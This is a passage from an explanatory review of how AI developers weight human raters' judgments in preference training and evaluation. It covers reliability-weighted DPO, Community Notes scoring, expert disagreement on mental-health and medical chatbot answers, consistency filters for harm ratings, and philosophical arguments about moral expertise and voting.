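where tanh is an S-shaped function and λ controls how strongly consistency matters. With the default λ of 1 and equally reliable raters, a 5–0 vote gets a multiplier of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51.

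Finally, the multiplier goes into the DPO loss:

loss = −w × ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss multiplied by a weight w. In DPO, an answer's score r is a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Ordinary DPO sets w to 1 for every pair. Because RGPO's w never falls below 0.5, the weights alone change the emphasis by a factor of less than two. Dropping a pair has a larger effect because it removes the pair's influence entirely.

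The reliability scores probably don't account for the difficulty of the pairs a rater happened to get, although Huang and colleagues say they do, because the error tables contain nothing about difficulty. Raters split on a hard pair, which leaves the estimated truth uncertain and gives everyone who voted only partial credit, so someone who receives mostly hard pairs will tend to look less reliable. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, extended Dawid and Skene's model to include each item's difficulty for a similar reason.

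### Results

The researchers used two datasets and looked only at ratings of helpfulness. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, some of them domain experts. The other dataset has 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, an earlier release in the Nvidia series. It doesn't identify raters, so the researchers treated everyone listed first as one rater, everyone listed second as another, and so on up to six.

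They trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The ordinary versions gave every rater's vote equal weight. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, first with equal votes and then with RGPO. The AlpacaEval figures correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Dataset and method | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
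|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 36.9% | 49.1% | 74.4% |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 43.7% → 46.6% | 50.8% → 52.0% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 36.1% → 37.6% | 73.1% → 80.1% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 53.1% | 54.6% → 55.8% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% → 31.8% | 35.0% → 36.7% | 44.3% → 46.4% | 74.8% → 76.9% |
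| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% → 40.3% | 6.1% → 26.1% | 31.0% → 38.5% | 56.7% → 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% → 38.8% | 40.0% → 41.8% | 47.6% → 48.2% | 76.4% → 78.5% |

If AlpacaEval without the length correction is included as a third measure, RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores and lowered four. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. The largest gains partly made up for losses caused by preference training. On HelpSteer2, SimPO cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back to only 26.1%, still below the model's score before preference training.

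It is less clear whether the gains come from knowing which raters are reliable or simply from dropping contested pairs. On MultiPref, the share of pairs labelled as ties rose from 12% with equal votes to 29% with RGPO, so the models trained on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177, or 19% fewer. The smaller training set would explain why training was about 19% faster with RGPO, which Huang and colleagues credit to less noise. They tested one simpler filter, which removed votes that raters had marked as unsure or as guesses. It helped less than RGPO, but it removed only 4% of votes. A fairer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO did, using a plain count of votes to choose them.

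Other results also suggest caution. When Llama was trained with DPO on MultiPref, most of the gain remained after the researchers removed the multipliers but kept the new labels. Using the multipliers without the reliability estimates hardly changed the AlpacaEval score and lowered the Arena-Hard score. Changing λ moved the AlpacaEval score between 36.1% and 39.1% with no clear pattern. This variation looks like noise, and it is as large as the whole improvement over ordinary DPO.

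The reliability scores are uncertain for many people. Huang and colleagues found that most MultiPref raters with scores below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs, so their low scores may be weak evidence about their judgment. In HelpSteer2, a "rater" is a position in a list that different people may fill. The positions differed in how generous and how decisive their ratings were, and RGPO may have learned from those differences, but its gains on HelpSteer2 are not evidence that it can identify reliable people.

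### When each example has only one label

RGPO needs several votes on each pair. Developers often can't afford that, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single labeler. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, propose a way to estimate reliability from one label per example, provided the data record who gave it. They train the language model and the reliability estimates together. If the model gives a label the probability P, and the question has K possible labels, the chance that a particular rater chooses that label is

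βP + (1 − β)/K,

where β is the rater's expertise. A rater with β = 1 answers as the model would, and one with β = 0 picks at random. Training adjusts the model and every β to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the rater's answer a probability of 0.5. If the rater's β is 0.9, the label's gradient is 95% as large as it would be in ordinary training. If β is 0.1, the gradient is only 18% as large.

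Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on real crowdworkers' labels of personal attacks, toxic comments and film reviews, using pools that combined the best and worst raters. With one label per example, the method was 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, the method made practically no difference.

Another simulation used three raters who answered every question, one right 90% of the time and two right 10% of the time. On a science quiz with four options, a model trained on Dawid and Skene's labels scored 19%, which is worse than guessing. The two bad raters' answers had led the method to treat the good rater as unreliable. Ordinary training on all the raw labels gave 45%, and REALM gave 57%. A plausible reason is that the good rater's answers fit the science the language model had already learned, while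 the others' didn't.

That advantage could become a problem on questions of value, where a rater might earn a high β by sharing preferences the model learned earlier. REALM also isn't designed for preference data, and it performs worst when there are only two options, as in a choice between A and B. On a two-option quiz, it estimated the expertise of a rater who was right 90% of the time at only 0.28 to 0.44.

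### Seven raters against three

All these methods treat disagreement as a sign of error, but raters can also disagree because they have different preferences. Suppose ten raters judge hundreds of pairs of equally accurate answers, one blunt and one gentle. Seven raters always prefer the blunt answer and three always prefer the gentle one. All ten read carefully and report their real preferences.

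With equal weights, the vote shares are 0.7 and 0.3, the consistency score is about 0.12, and RGPO's multiplier is 0.56. The method reduces these pairs' influence on training because people disagree about them.

Dawid and Skene's procedure starts from the majority vote, so it treats the blunt answer as "correct" on every pair. It therefore scores the seven raters as always right and the three as always wrong, and another round doesn't change these scores. If the three raters' reliability falls to zero, their votes stop counting, the consistency score becomes 1, and the multiplier rises to 0.88. RGPO then treats a 7–3 split as unanimous. The error tables go further and count each vote for a gentle answer as evidence for the blunt one, like the negative weights in Shapley and Grofman's formula.

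Real raters are less predictable. If each followed their camp on 90% of pairs, the estimated reliabilities would be about 0.9 and 0.1, and a 7–3 split along camp lines would have a consistency score of about 0.73. The effect is much smaller if most of the work is factual. If everyone answers correctly on the 80% of pairs that concern facts, and the camps differ only on the rest, the minority's reliability is 0.8 and the majority's is 1, which raises the score of a 7–3 split only from 0.12 to 0.18. But the three minority raters also lose influence on the factual pairs, although they answered all of them correctly.

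Huang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that the true preference in their model "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and is a statistical estimate that combines conflicting views. That description is reasonable, and a majority vote would also have chosen the blunt answers. RGPO can also give minorities some protection, since it drops many contested pairs as ties, but it wouldn't drop any in the invented example because nobody votes for a tie and the split is so regular. The trained model still learns the majority's taste as confidently as it would learn a fact. The benchmarks can't detect this problem because they measure how often one AI judge prefers an answer, not which users would be less happy with it.

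The votes alone don't show whether the three raters are incompetent or want something different. Golden questions, which are pairs with a known factual answer, could help. If the three do as well on them as the other raters, a developer has little reason to call their other votes mistakes. They would also pass a check against their own earlier answers, since they are perfectly consistent.

### Community Notes

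Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is built on the opposite assumption, that patterns of disagreement probably reflect people's viewpoints. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

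The core of the published algorithm is a matrix factorization. It takes a large, mostly empty table of raters and notes, and looks for a few numbers per rater and per note that reproduce the ratings. The predicted rating is

baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The algorithm infers viewpoints from the ratings alone by finding the scale that best explains who likes which notes, which often resembles the political left–right spectrum. The fitting procedure penalises large values, more heavily for the generosity and helpfulness terms than for the viewpoint terms. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible, and a note gets a high helpfulness score only for support that viewpoint doesn't explain. Under the published rules, the basic threshold for showing a note has been a helpfulness score of 0.40.

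Suppose the ten raters from the last example rate notes. The seven have a viewpoint of +1, the three have a viewpoint of −1, and the baseline is 0.5. We ignore generosity and the penalties. If the seven call a note helpful and the three don't, a note viewpoint of 0.5 fully explains the ratings, because the prediction is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the seven and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the three. The note's helpfulness score is therefore zero, and X wouldn't show the note even though 70% of the raters called it helpful. The score would also be zero if the split were 9–1. If all ten raters call a note helpful, its viewpoint is zero and its helpfulness score is 0.5, which is above the threshold.

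The algorithm also considers raters' records. After a first round of scoring, it checks how often each person's ratings matched the notes' outcomes, excludes people whose ratings matched too rarely, and calculates the scores again. This still tests agreement, but it compares raters with outcomes that needed support from both sides, so a majority can't disqualify a minority just by outnumbering it. X has since added more models and checks to this core algorithm.

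The main drawback is that the system often reaches no decision. Only a small minority of proposed notes appear, and those can arrive after most people have seen the post. An accurate note may fail because one side dislikes its conclusion, and a note can pass with a mistake that both sides share. A single viewpoint scale also misses disagreements that don't follow that scale.

Disagreement between raters is harder for an AI developer to leave unresolved than it is for X, because X can leave a post without a note but a chatbot has to answer the user. If one camp wants blunt answers and the other wants gentle ones, this kind of score favors neither, and the developer must find a third answer that both like, let users choose, or decide on other grounds. The method also needs overlapping ratings and a record of which rater gave each one. This rules out datasets without rater identities, like HelpSteer2,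 and datasets in which most pairs have only one label, like InstructGPT's.

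## Three psychiatrists rating AI answers on mental health

Unlike the specialists who checked AI research reports, psychiatrists who rate a chatbot's reply to someone in distress can't be scored against an answer key. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three certified psychiatrists would at least agree with each other.

The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, drinking and ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one heavy drinker only hints at an "elaborate" after-work routine, while another admits to drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 answers.

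The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the rating scales and practising together. Each then rated every answer alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. The researchers interviewed them afterwards.

### Poor agreement, above all on boundaries

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. The table shows both, along with each psychiatrist's average rating.

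| Factor | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
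| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

The largest gap, 1.69 points, was on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explains the AI's limits and when to seek professional help. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A rated 4.

Alpha can be negative just because one rater consistently scores higher than another. If one rater gives four answers 4, 4, 5 and 5, and another gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3, they rank the answers identically, but alpha is −0.40. Jafari and colleagues interpret their negative alpha as disagreement worse than chance, in which one rater scored high when the others scored low. But the ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists tended, if anything, to rank the answers in the same order.

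To compare topics, the researchers measured how far the three ratings lay, on average, from their mean. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. This measure averaged 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari told Stanford (2026) that "the problem is worst in the areas of highest risk". Suicide and self-harm also rank first in the paper's abstract, but in its detailed results hallucinations are marginally higher, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the p-value overstates the evidence because the researchers compared one of the highest of ten categories with the lowest.

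### Three outlooks, one certification

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. A put safety first and asked "could this hurt someone?" about every answer. An answer that avoided harm generally passed, even if it did little else. B cared most about whether the user would keep talking and seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat. C emphasised culture and the user's circumstances. Because a chatbot can't know these, C gave a high boundaries score only to answers that explicitly said they came from an AI and not a professional. On boundaries, A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

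Certification can't determine whose rating should count more, because all three psychiatrists have it. More detailed credentials don't settle it either. B has the most clinical experience, 13 years against C's 8 and A's 4, but only C has a PhD. Weighting by agreement would give C's boundaries ratings less weight as unreliable, although C applied one rule almost without exception. Equal weights give an average boundaries score of about 3.2, but a 3 on the rubric is for an answer with a partial disclaimer, which is not what A or C typically meant.

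### Splitting a rating into a forecast and a priority

A rating like this combines a forecast with a priority. The psychiatrist predicts whether a reply will lead someone to get help, which an organiser could in principle check, and also judges how much safety should count against keeping the user engaged or suiting people from many cultures.

The AI might give the user who admits to heavy drinking warm, practical advice and recommend seeing a doctor, but never mention that it is an AI. A might rate the answer's boundaries 4, and C might rate them 2. The developer could instead ask the raters what would happen if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI. The next table shows three imaginary raters' forecasts for every 100 users, and how bad each considers losing one user compared with the good of getting one user to a doctor.

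| Rater | Extra users who see a doctor | Extra users who leave the chat | Cost of one user leaving | Net benefit of the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Q | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 |

Q and R both oppose the reminder, so they would appear to agree on an ordinary rating scale. But their reasons differ, because Q disagrees with P only about the forecast and R only about priorities.

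The developer could show the reminder to a random half of users who agree to take part, and count what happens. If five more users in every 100 see a doctor and five more leave, Q's forecast was wrong and Q should now support the reminder, while R, whose forecast was right, can still oppose it. The developer could then give P and R more weight than Q on similar forecasts. But the trial can't determine whether a lost user should count as 0.4 or 1.5, and accurate forecasting doesn't give a rater the authority to set that figure.

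Even the forecasts can be hard to check. If the reminder raised the share of users who see a doctor from 20% to 25%, a trial would need about 1,100 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a fall in suicide attempts from 0.5% to 0.4% would take about 70,000 in each group, and experimenting on people at risk would raise ethical problems. Developers would mostly have to measure substitutes, such as whether users contacted a helpline. Certification is weak evidence of skill at these forecasts. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

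They propose that experts declare their clinical outlook before rating, and that developers keep the ratings separate by outlook. This would preserve the difference between A and C, but it wouldn't show how much of that difference a trial could resolve.

### Is the disagreement principled?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that more calibration wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The interviews support this conclusion on boundaries, because C described the rule that explains the many 2s. The evidence is weaker for the other factors. The researchers conducted the interviews after the ratings to explain the patterns they had found, and people can often give a coherent reason for a judgment they made on impulse.

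The harm ratings also don't fit the paper's account of the raters. On the printed scales, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C, who gave the highest scores, rated the answers as the safest, and B, who cared most about engagement, rated them as the most harmful. Jafari and colleagues instead take C's high scores to mean that C saw more danger than the others, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. C could reasonably find an answer both harmless and inadequate, but that isn't the unified outlook the paper describes. The scores also rule out the simplest alternative, that C marks everything harshly.

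The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement, because its boundaries scale covers both stating the AI's role and recommending professional care. A 2 means the answer has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 means it has a clear role statement and recommends care when needed. An answer that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C based the rating on the missing statement and A on the recommendation, a difference that could arise even between two people with identical principles.

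Several explanations would thus produce the same numbers, and each needs a different test.

| Explanation | Steady gaps between raters? | Low ICC? | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different priorities | Yes | Yes | Ask for forecasts and priorities separately |
| Different forecasts | Yes | Yes | Measure what users do |
| Different use of the scale | Yes | Yes | Split combined items and have everyone rate the same reference answers |
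| Inconsistent raters | No | Yes | Show some answers twice |
| Answers of similar quality | No | Yes | Add some clearly bad answers |

The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. The last explanation is restriction of range, which also weakens correlations among experts. If the raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the ICC is 0.67 when the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, but only 0.25 when that quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The average harm ratings, all between 3.9 and 4.8, suggest that few answers were dangerous.

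The study's synthetic messages could have increased disagreement, because the psychiatrists had to imagine the person behind a few sentences. As B put it, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Without patient outcomes, we can't tell whether a disagreement comes from a mistaken forecast or a difference of principle. Having only three raters wouldn't create the gaps between their ratings, but it leaves open whether C's ratings reflect a school of psychiatry or only C's own views.

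### When the rubric decides in advance

Clinicians can agree about suicide risk if someone else has already defined a good answer. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026), six clinicians from the mental health company Spring Health rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their overall alpha was 0.77.

Their rubric lists specific behaviours. Failing to ask about suicidal thoughts when there are signs of risk counts as "high potential for harm", while failing to mention being an AI counts as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", so the clinicians didn't have to settle the question that divided A and C. They also worked for the same employer and received feedback after every 30 conversations, which may have brought their ratings closer together.

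This result suggests that expert ratings of suicide risk can be reliable. It shows that clinicians can apply a rule consistently, but not that they would have chosen the rule or that it protects users. The three clinicians still weren't unanimous on a quarter of the ratings, and their most common disagreement was between the best and worst ratings, "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This may be partly because a single serious failing is enough for the worst rating, so a clinician who overlooks it may give the best one.

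### Physicians grading medical answers

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, has many more raters. Physicians judge whether an answer meets a stated criterion, such as one on emergency referrals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had just two raters.

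The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but corrected for chance, their agreement is only about 0.36, not far above the psychiatrists' ICC of 0.27 over all factors. The correction is large because the physicians said that the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two people who said so at random at that rate would agree on 65% of cases. The same caution applies to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71–77% of the time on whether answers about mental health were desirable.

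Unlike the three psychiatrists, the HealthBench physicians were about equally lenient. The physician's identity explained just 2.4% of the variation in judgments, so correcting for strict and generous raters would change little. Some physicians may still be right more often than others, but this figure doesn't measure that.

Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. When the medical facts themselves were uncertain, the rate was only 13.4%. This fits B's remark about imagining different people, and suggests that developers should give raters more detail about the user before adjusting any rater's weight. That would solve only part of the problem, since these categories explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

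### Experts, crowds and the people seeking support

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared how three experts, crowdworkers and AI models rated 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The study used 21 questions from four rating schemes. The median agreement between experts was 0.58 on a chance-corrected measure closely related to the ICC. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.60. The crowdworkers' median agreement with the experts was 0.33, although the paper's discussion gives it as 0.20.

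The experts agreed most about visible behaviour. Their median agreement was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the person's feelings. Breaking a broad judgment into observable parts seems to help, as it did in Bentley's study. The replies may also have differed more in quality than those the psychiatrists rated, because people wrote many of them and some were dismissive.

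In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive in one dataset, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. The experts never disagreed with each other in this way.

The experts were consistent, but in another dataset crowdworkers' ratings matched support seekers' own ratings better than the experts' did on six of nine questions, with median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and support seekers may both have rated generously, which would make their ratings look alike. If the result holds, a developer who wants to forecast whether users will feel understood should give crowdworkers more weight. But a reply can make a user feel understood without helping them, so experts may still be better at forecasting whether it helps.

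## Judgments of harm and value: accuracy, consistency or equal say

On a question of value, developers often have no correct answer to test raters against, but they can still check whether each rater is consistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should do this before combining ratings. By their figures, which both overstate the filter's effect, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

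### Removing the less consistent half

The harm ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). An AI model had written versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and nearly two-thirds of the prompts chosen for rating came from the middle three.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency indirectly. Three AI models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as child harm and privacy. For each rater, and each theme in which that person had rated at least five prompts, the researchers calculated

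inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same rater's scores.

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio and treated the half above it as inconsistent.

They then simulated small panels. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters from the whole pool, from the consistent half or from the inconsistent half, and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with the whole pool, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts (11.3%) when only consistent raters voted, and on 11 when only inconsistent raters did. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to be the sum of the two, or 28 of 150 prompts. Similarly, the 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so removing one half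 moves the overall average by about half of that, or 6.6 points. With so many borderline prompts, some verdicts would also flip if a random half of the raters were removed, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency. A rater who gives every prompt about child safety a 90 and every prompt about finance a 20, without reading further, gets a perfect ratio of 0. Another rater reads closely and scores the five prompts in each theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, because some are harmless and others are dangerous. That rater's ratio is slightly above 1, which counts as no better than random. Since Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were, the filter may have removed some of the most discerning raters.

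The ratio also depends more on the theme than on the rater. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation that raters' traits don't explain, and differences between raters for only about 11%. Raters don't divide into reliable and unreliable groups, so splitting them at the median separates many who are nearly alike.

The paper also has more direct evidence that raters are inconsistent. Some people in PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, scored the same answer more than once, and one of them gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the time a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. But this doesn't mean that inconsistent raters deserve less weight.

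### Careless or torn

A rater can be consistent without paying attention. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied two datasets whose organisers had already identified unreliable raters. Most of these raters answered much like everyone else. The few who stood out gave almost the same answer every time, so they would pass any test that only checks whether raters answer repeated questions the same way.

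One of the datasets was DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had flagged raters who gave every conversation the same label, so part of this pattern comes from how they defined unreliability. But the pattern also explains why common filters fail. Just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", so someone who always clicks "safe" usually agrees with other people, while a careful dissenter doesn't. Fleisig and colleagues found that filters often removed dissenters, and worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters, although 15% to 19% were unreliable.

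People can also be inconsistent because a choice is hard. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 404 people who decided which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants saw six of the pairs repeatedly over three to five sessions, and departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent on pairs they found difficult, and people who considered more of the patients' characteristics were less consistent than people who considered few. Weighting raters by consistency would therefore favour someone who always chooses the patient with more years to gain and ignores children, waiting time and everything else. Carelessness probably contributed too, because the group with the most erratic choices and priorities answered faster than a group whose choices varied but whose priorities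 were stable.

A developer can partly separate the two causes by choosing which questions to repeat. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked similar questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their second study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, but 86% to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided people.

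A rater who flips a coin on a fifth of all questions will depart from their usual answer about 10% of the time, even on easy ones. Repeating a few dozen easy questions therefore catches carelessness, provided the right answer varies enough to expose people who always click the same one. When a rater changes their mind only on hard questions, the developer has learned something about the questions and has little reason to lower the rater's weight.

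### Three roles and the weights they imply

A rater's role determines whether consistency, accuracy or neither should set the rater's weight. The philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*: raters can extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Coyne discusses how to select, check and combine raters in each role, which implies rules for weighting them.

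Suppose a user asks an AI how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app without exploiting them. PluriHarms raters gave a prompt like this an average rating of 48, close to the middle of the scale. Five raters judge whether the AI's answer is harmful. P and Q say no, and R, S and T say yes.

If the raters extend the designers' judgment, the correct answer is whatever the designers would have said. A rater's weight should be log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of earlier cases on which they matched the designers. Suppose P matched them 90% of the time and the others 60%. The votes for "not harmful" carry odds of 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, and the votes for "harmful" carry 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.4. If both verdicts were equally likely beforehand and the raters' errors are independent, there is an 80% chance that the designers would say "not harmful". If the designers look at the case themselves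 and disagree with the result, they can overrule it.

If the raters supply evidence about a fact, such as whether the answer would help attackers, the same formula applies, but p is now each rater's accuracy on security questions with known answers. If R is a security engineer who is right 90% of the time and the others are right 60% of the time, the odds are now 20.25 to 2.25 in favor of "harmful", which means a 90% probability that the answer would help attackers.

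Raters can also provide evidence of public opinion, in which case each rater's weight should reflect how many people they represent. If half of the public is under 40, and P and Q are the only raters under 40, their ratings should make up half of the estimate. The estimated share of people who find the answer harmful is then 50%, although 60% of the raters said it was. Coyne would report this share rather than a yes or no, because the developer wants to know how opinion is divided.

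If the raters hold authority, they resemble a small legislature. Each has one vote, even if some are right more often than others, so a three-to-two vote for "harmful" settles the question. In Coyne's view, this authority requires a random or representative panel, and probably also the company's agreement to accept the result. A panel of five would hardly qualify, but a panel of five hundred would also give each member one vote.

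| Role | What sets the weight | Result for the five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Past agreement with the designers | 80% chance they would say "not harmful" |
| Evidence about a fact | Accuracy on questions with known answers | 90% chance the answer helps attackers |
| Evidence about public opinion | Number of people each rater stands for | 50% of people find it harmful |
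| Authority | One vote for each member of a representative panel | "Harmful" wins 3–2 |

A filter like the one Ghafouri and colleagues used could be reasonable in the first two rows, if tests showed that the remaining raters matched the designers or the facts better. In the last row, it would deny half the panel a vote. Coyne also warns against mixing roles, for example by presenting raters as the public's representatives while dropping those who disagree with the company. The company would then appear to share responsibility for its model's behaviour while keeping control of it.

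A single harm rating may involve all of these questions, so Coyne recommends splitting it into separate ratings, each with its own raters and rules. Coyne accepts that someone must still decide how to combine the results, and points out that developers can again ask whether that decision should follow the designers' judgment, evidence or a representative body.

### Are some people better at moral judgment?

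If some people are better than others at telling right from wrong, moral questions might be more like factual ones, and developers could give those people's ratings more weight. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people trained in ethics should reach sound moral conclusions more often than others, because they know the main moral concepts, can spot bad arguments, and have time to collect facts and think about them. Practice might help too. A member of a hospital ethics committee has seen many difficult cases and knows what tends to happen to the patients.

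Expertise needs feedback to grow, but moral judgments often don't get it. The ethics committee may learn that a patient died, but not whether it was right to respect the patient's refusal of treatment. Experience can therefore improve its forecasts more reliably than its moral priorities.

Nobody has a list of correct answers to moral questions, so researchers have tested whether philosophers at least resist influences that everyone agrees are irrelevant. According to Kevin Tobia and colleagues, a defender of philosophers' intuitions has to show that these intuitions differ from other people's and are less affected by irrelevant factors.

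Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral scenarios in different orders. Some of the scenarios were about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. The order changed all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so they had not simply applied principles they already held.

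*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015) tested whether reflection would make philosophers' judgments less susceptible to wording and order. It used the trolley problem, in which people decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and a choice between two responses to an epidemic. In the classic version of the epidemic task, people prefer a sure result when they read how many patients it saves, and a gamble when they read how many die, although the numbers are the same. The philosophers were as susceptible as other academics to wording and order. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other descriptions of the case did not reduce the effects.

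Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that later work has confirmed the order effects. However, when Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five common biases, the ethicists did slightly better on some of them.

All of these experiments measured quick reactions to short puzzles, which is similar to rating AI outputs, so they give developers little reason to give an ethicist's ratings more weight than anyone else's. They don't show whether ethicists do better over weeks of reading and argument, which would matter more for writing the guidelines that raters follow. Developers can deal with order effects more easily by showing each rater the items in a different random order, so that the effects largely cancel out.

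### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Even if some people did have better moral judgment, they might not be entitled to more votes. John Stuart Mill thought they were, and in 1861 he proposed extra votes for better-educated citizens. He would have preferred to measure education with an examination, but Britain had no trustworthy national one, so he suggested using people's occupations as a credential instead.

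In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others doesn't by itself justify having power over them, and he calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy. A dietician may know better than you what you should eat, but that doesn't give them a right to control your meals. He holds that power over others needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. He also worries that educated people may share biases that come with their social position, which could do more harm than their education does good.

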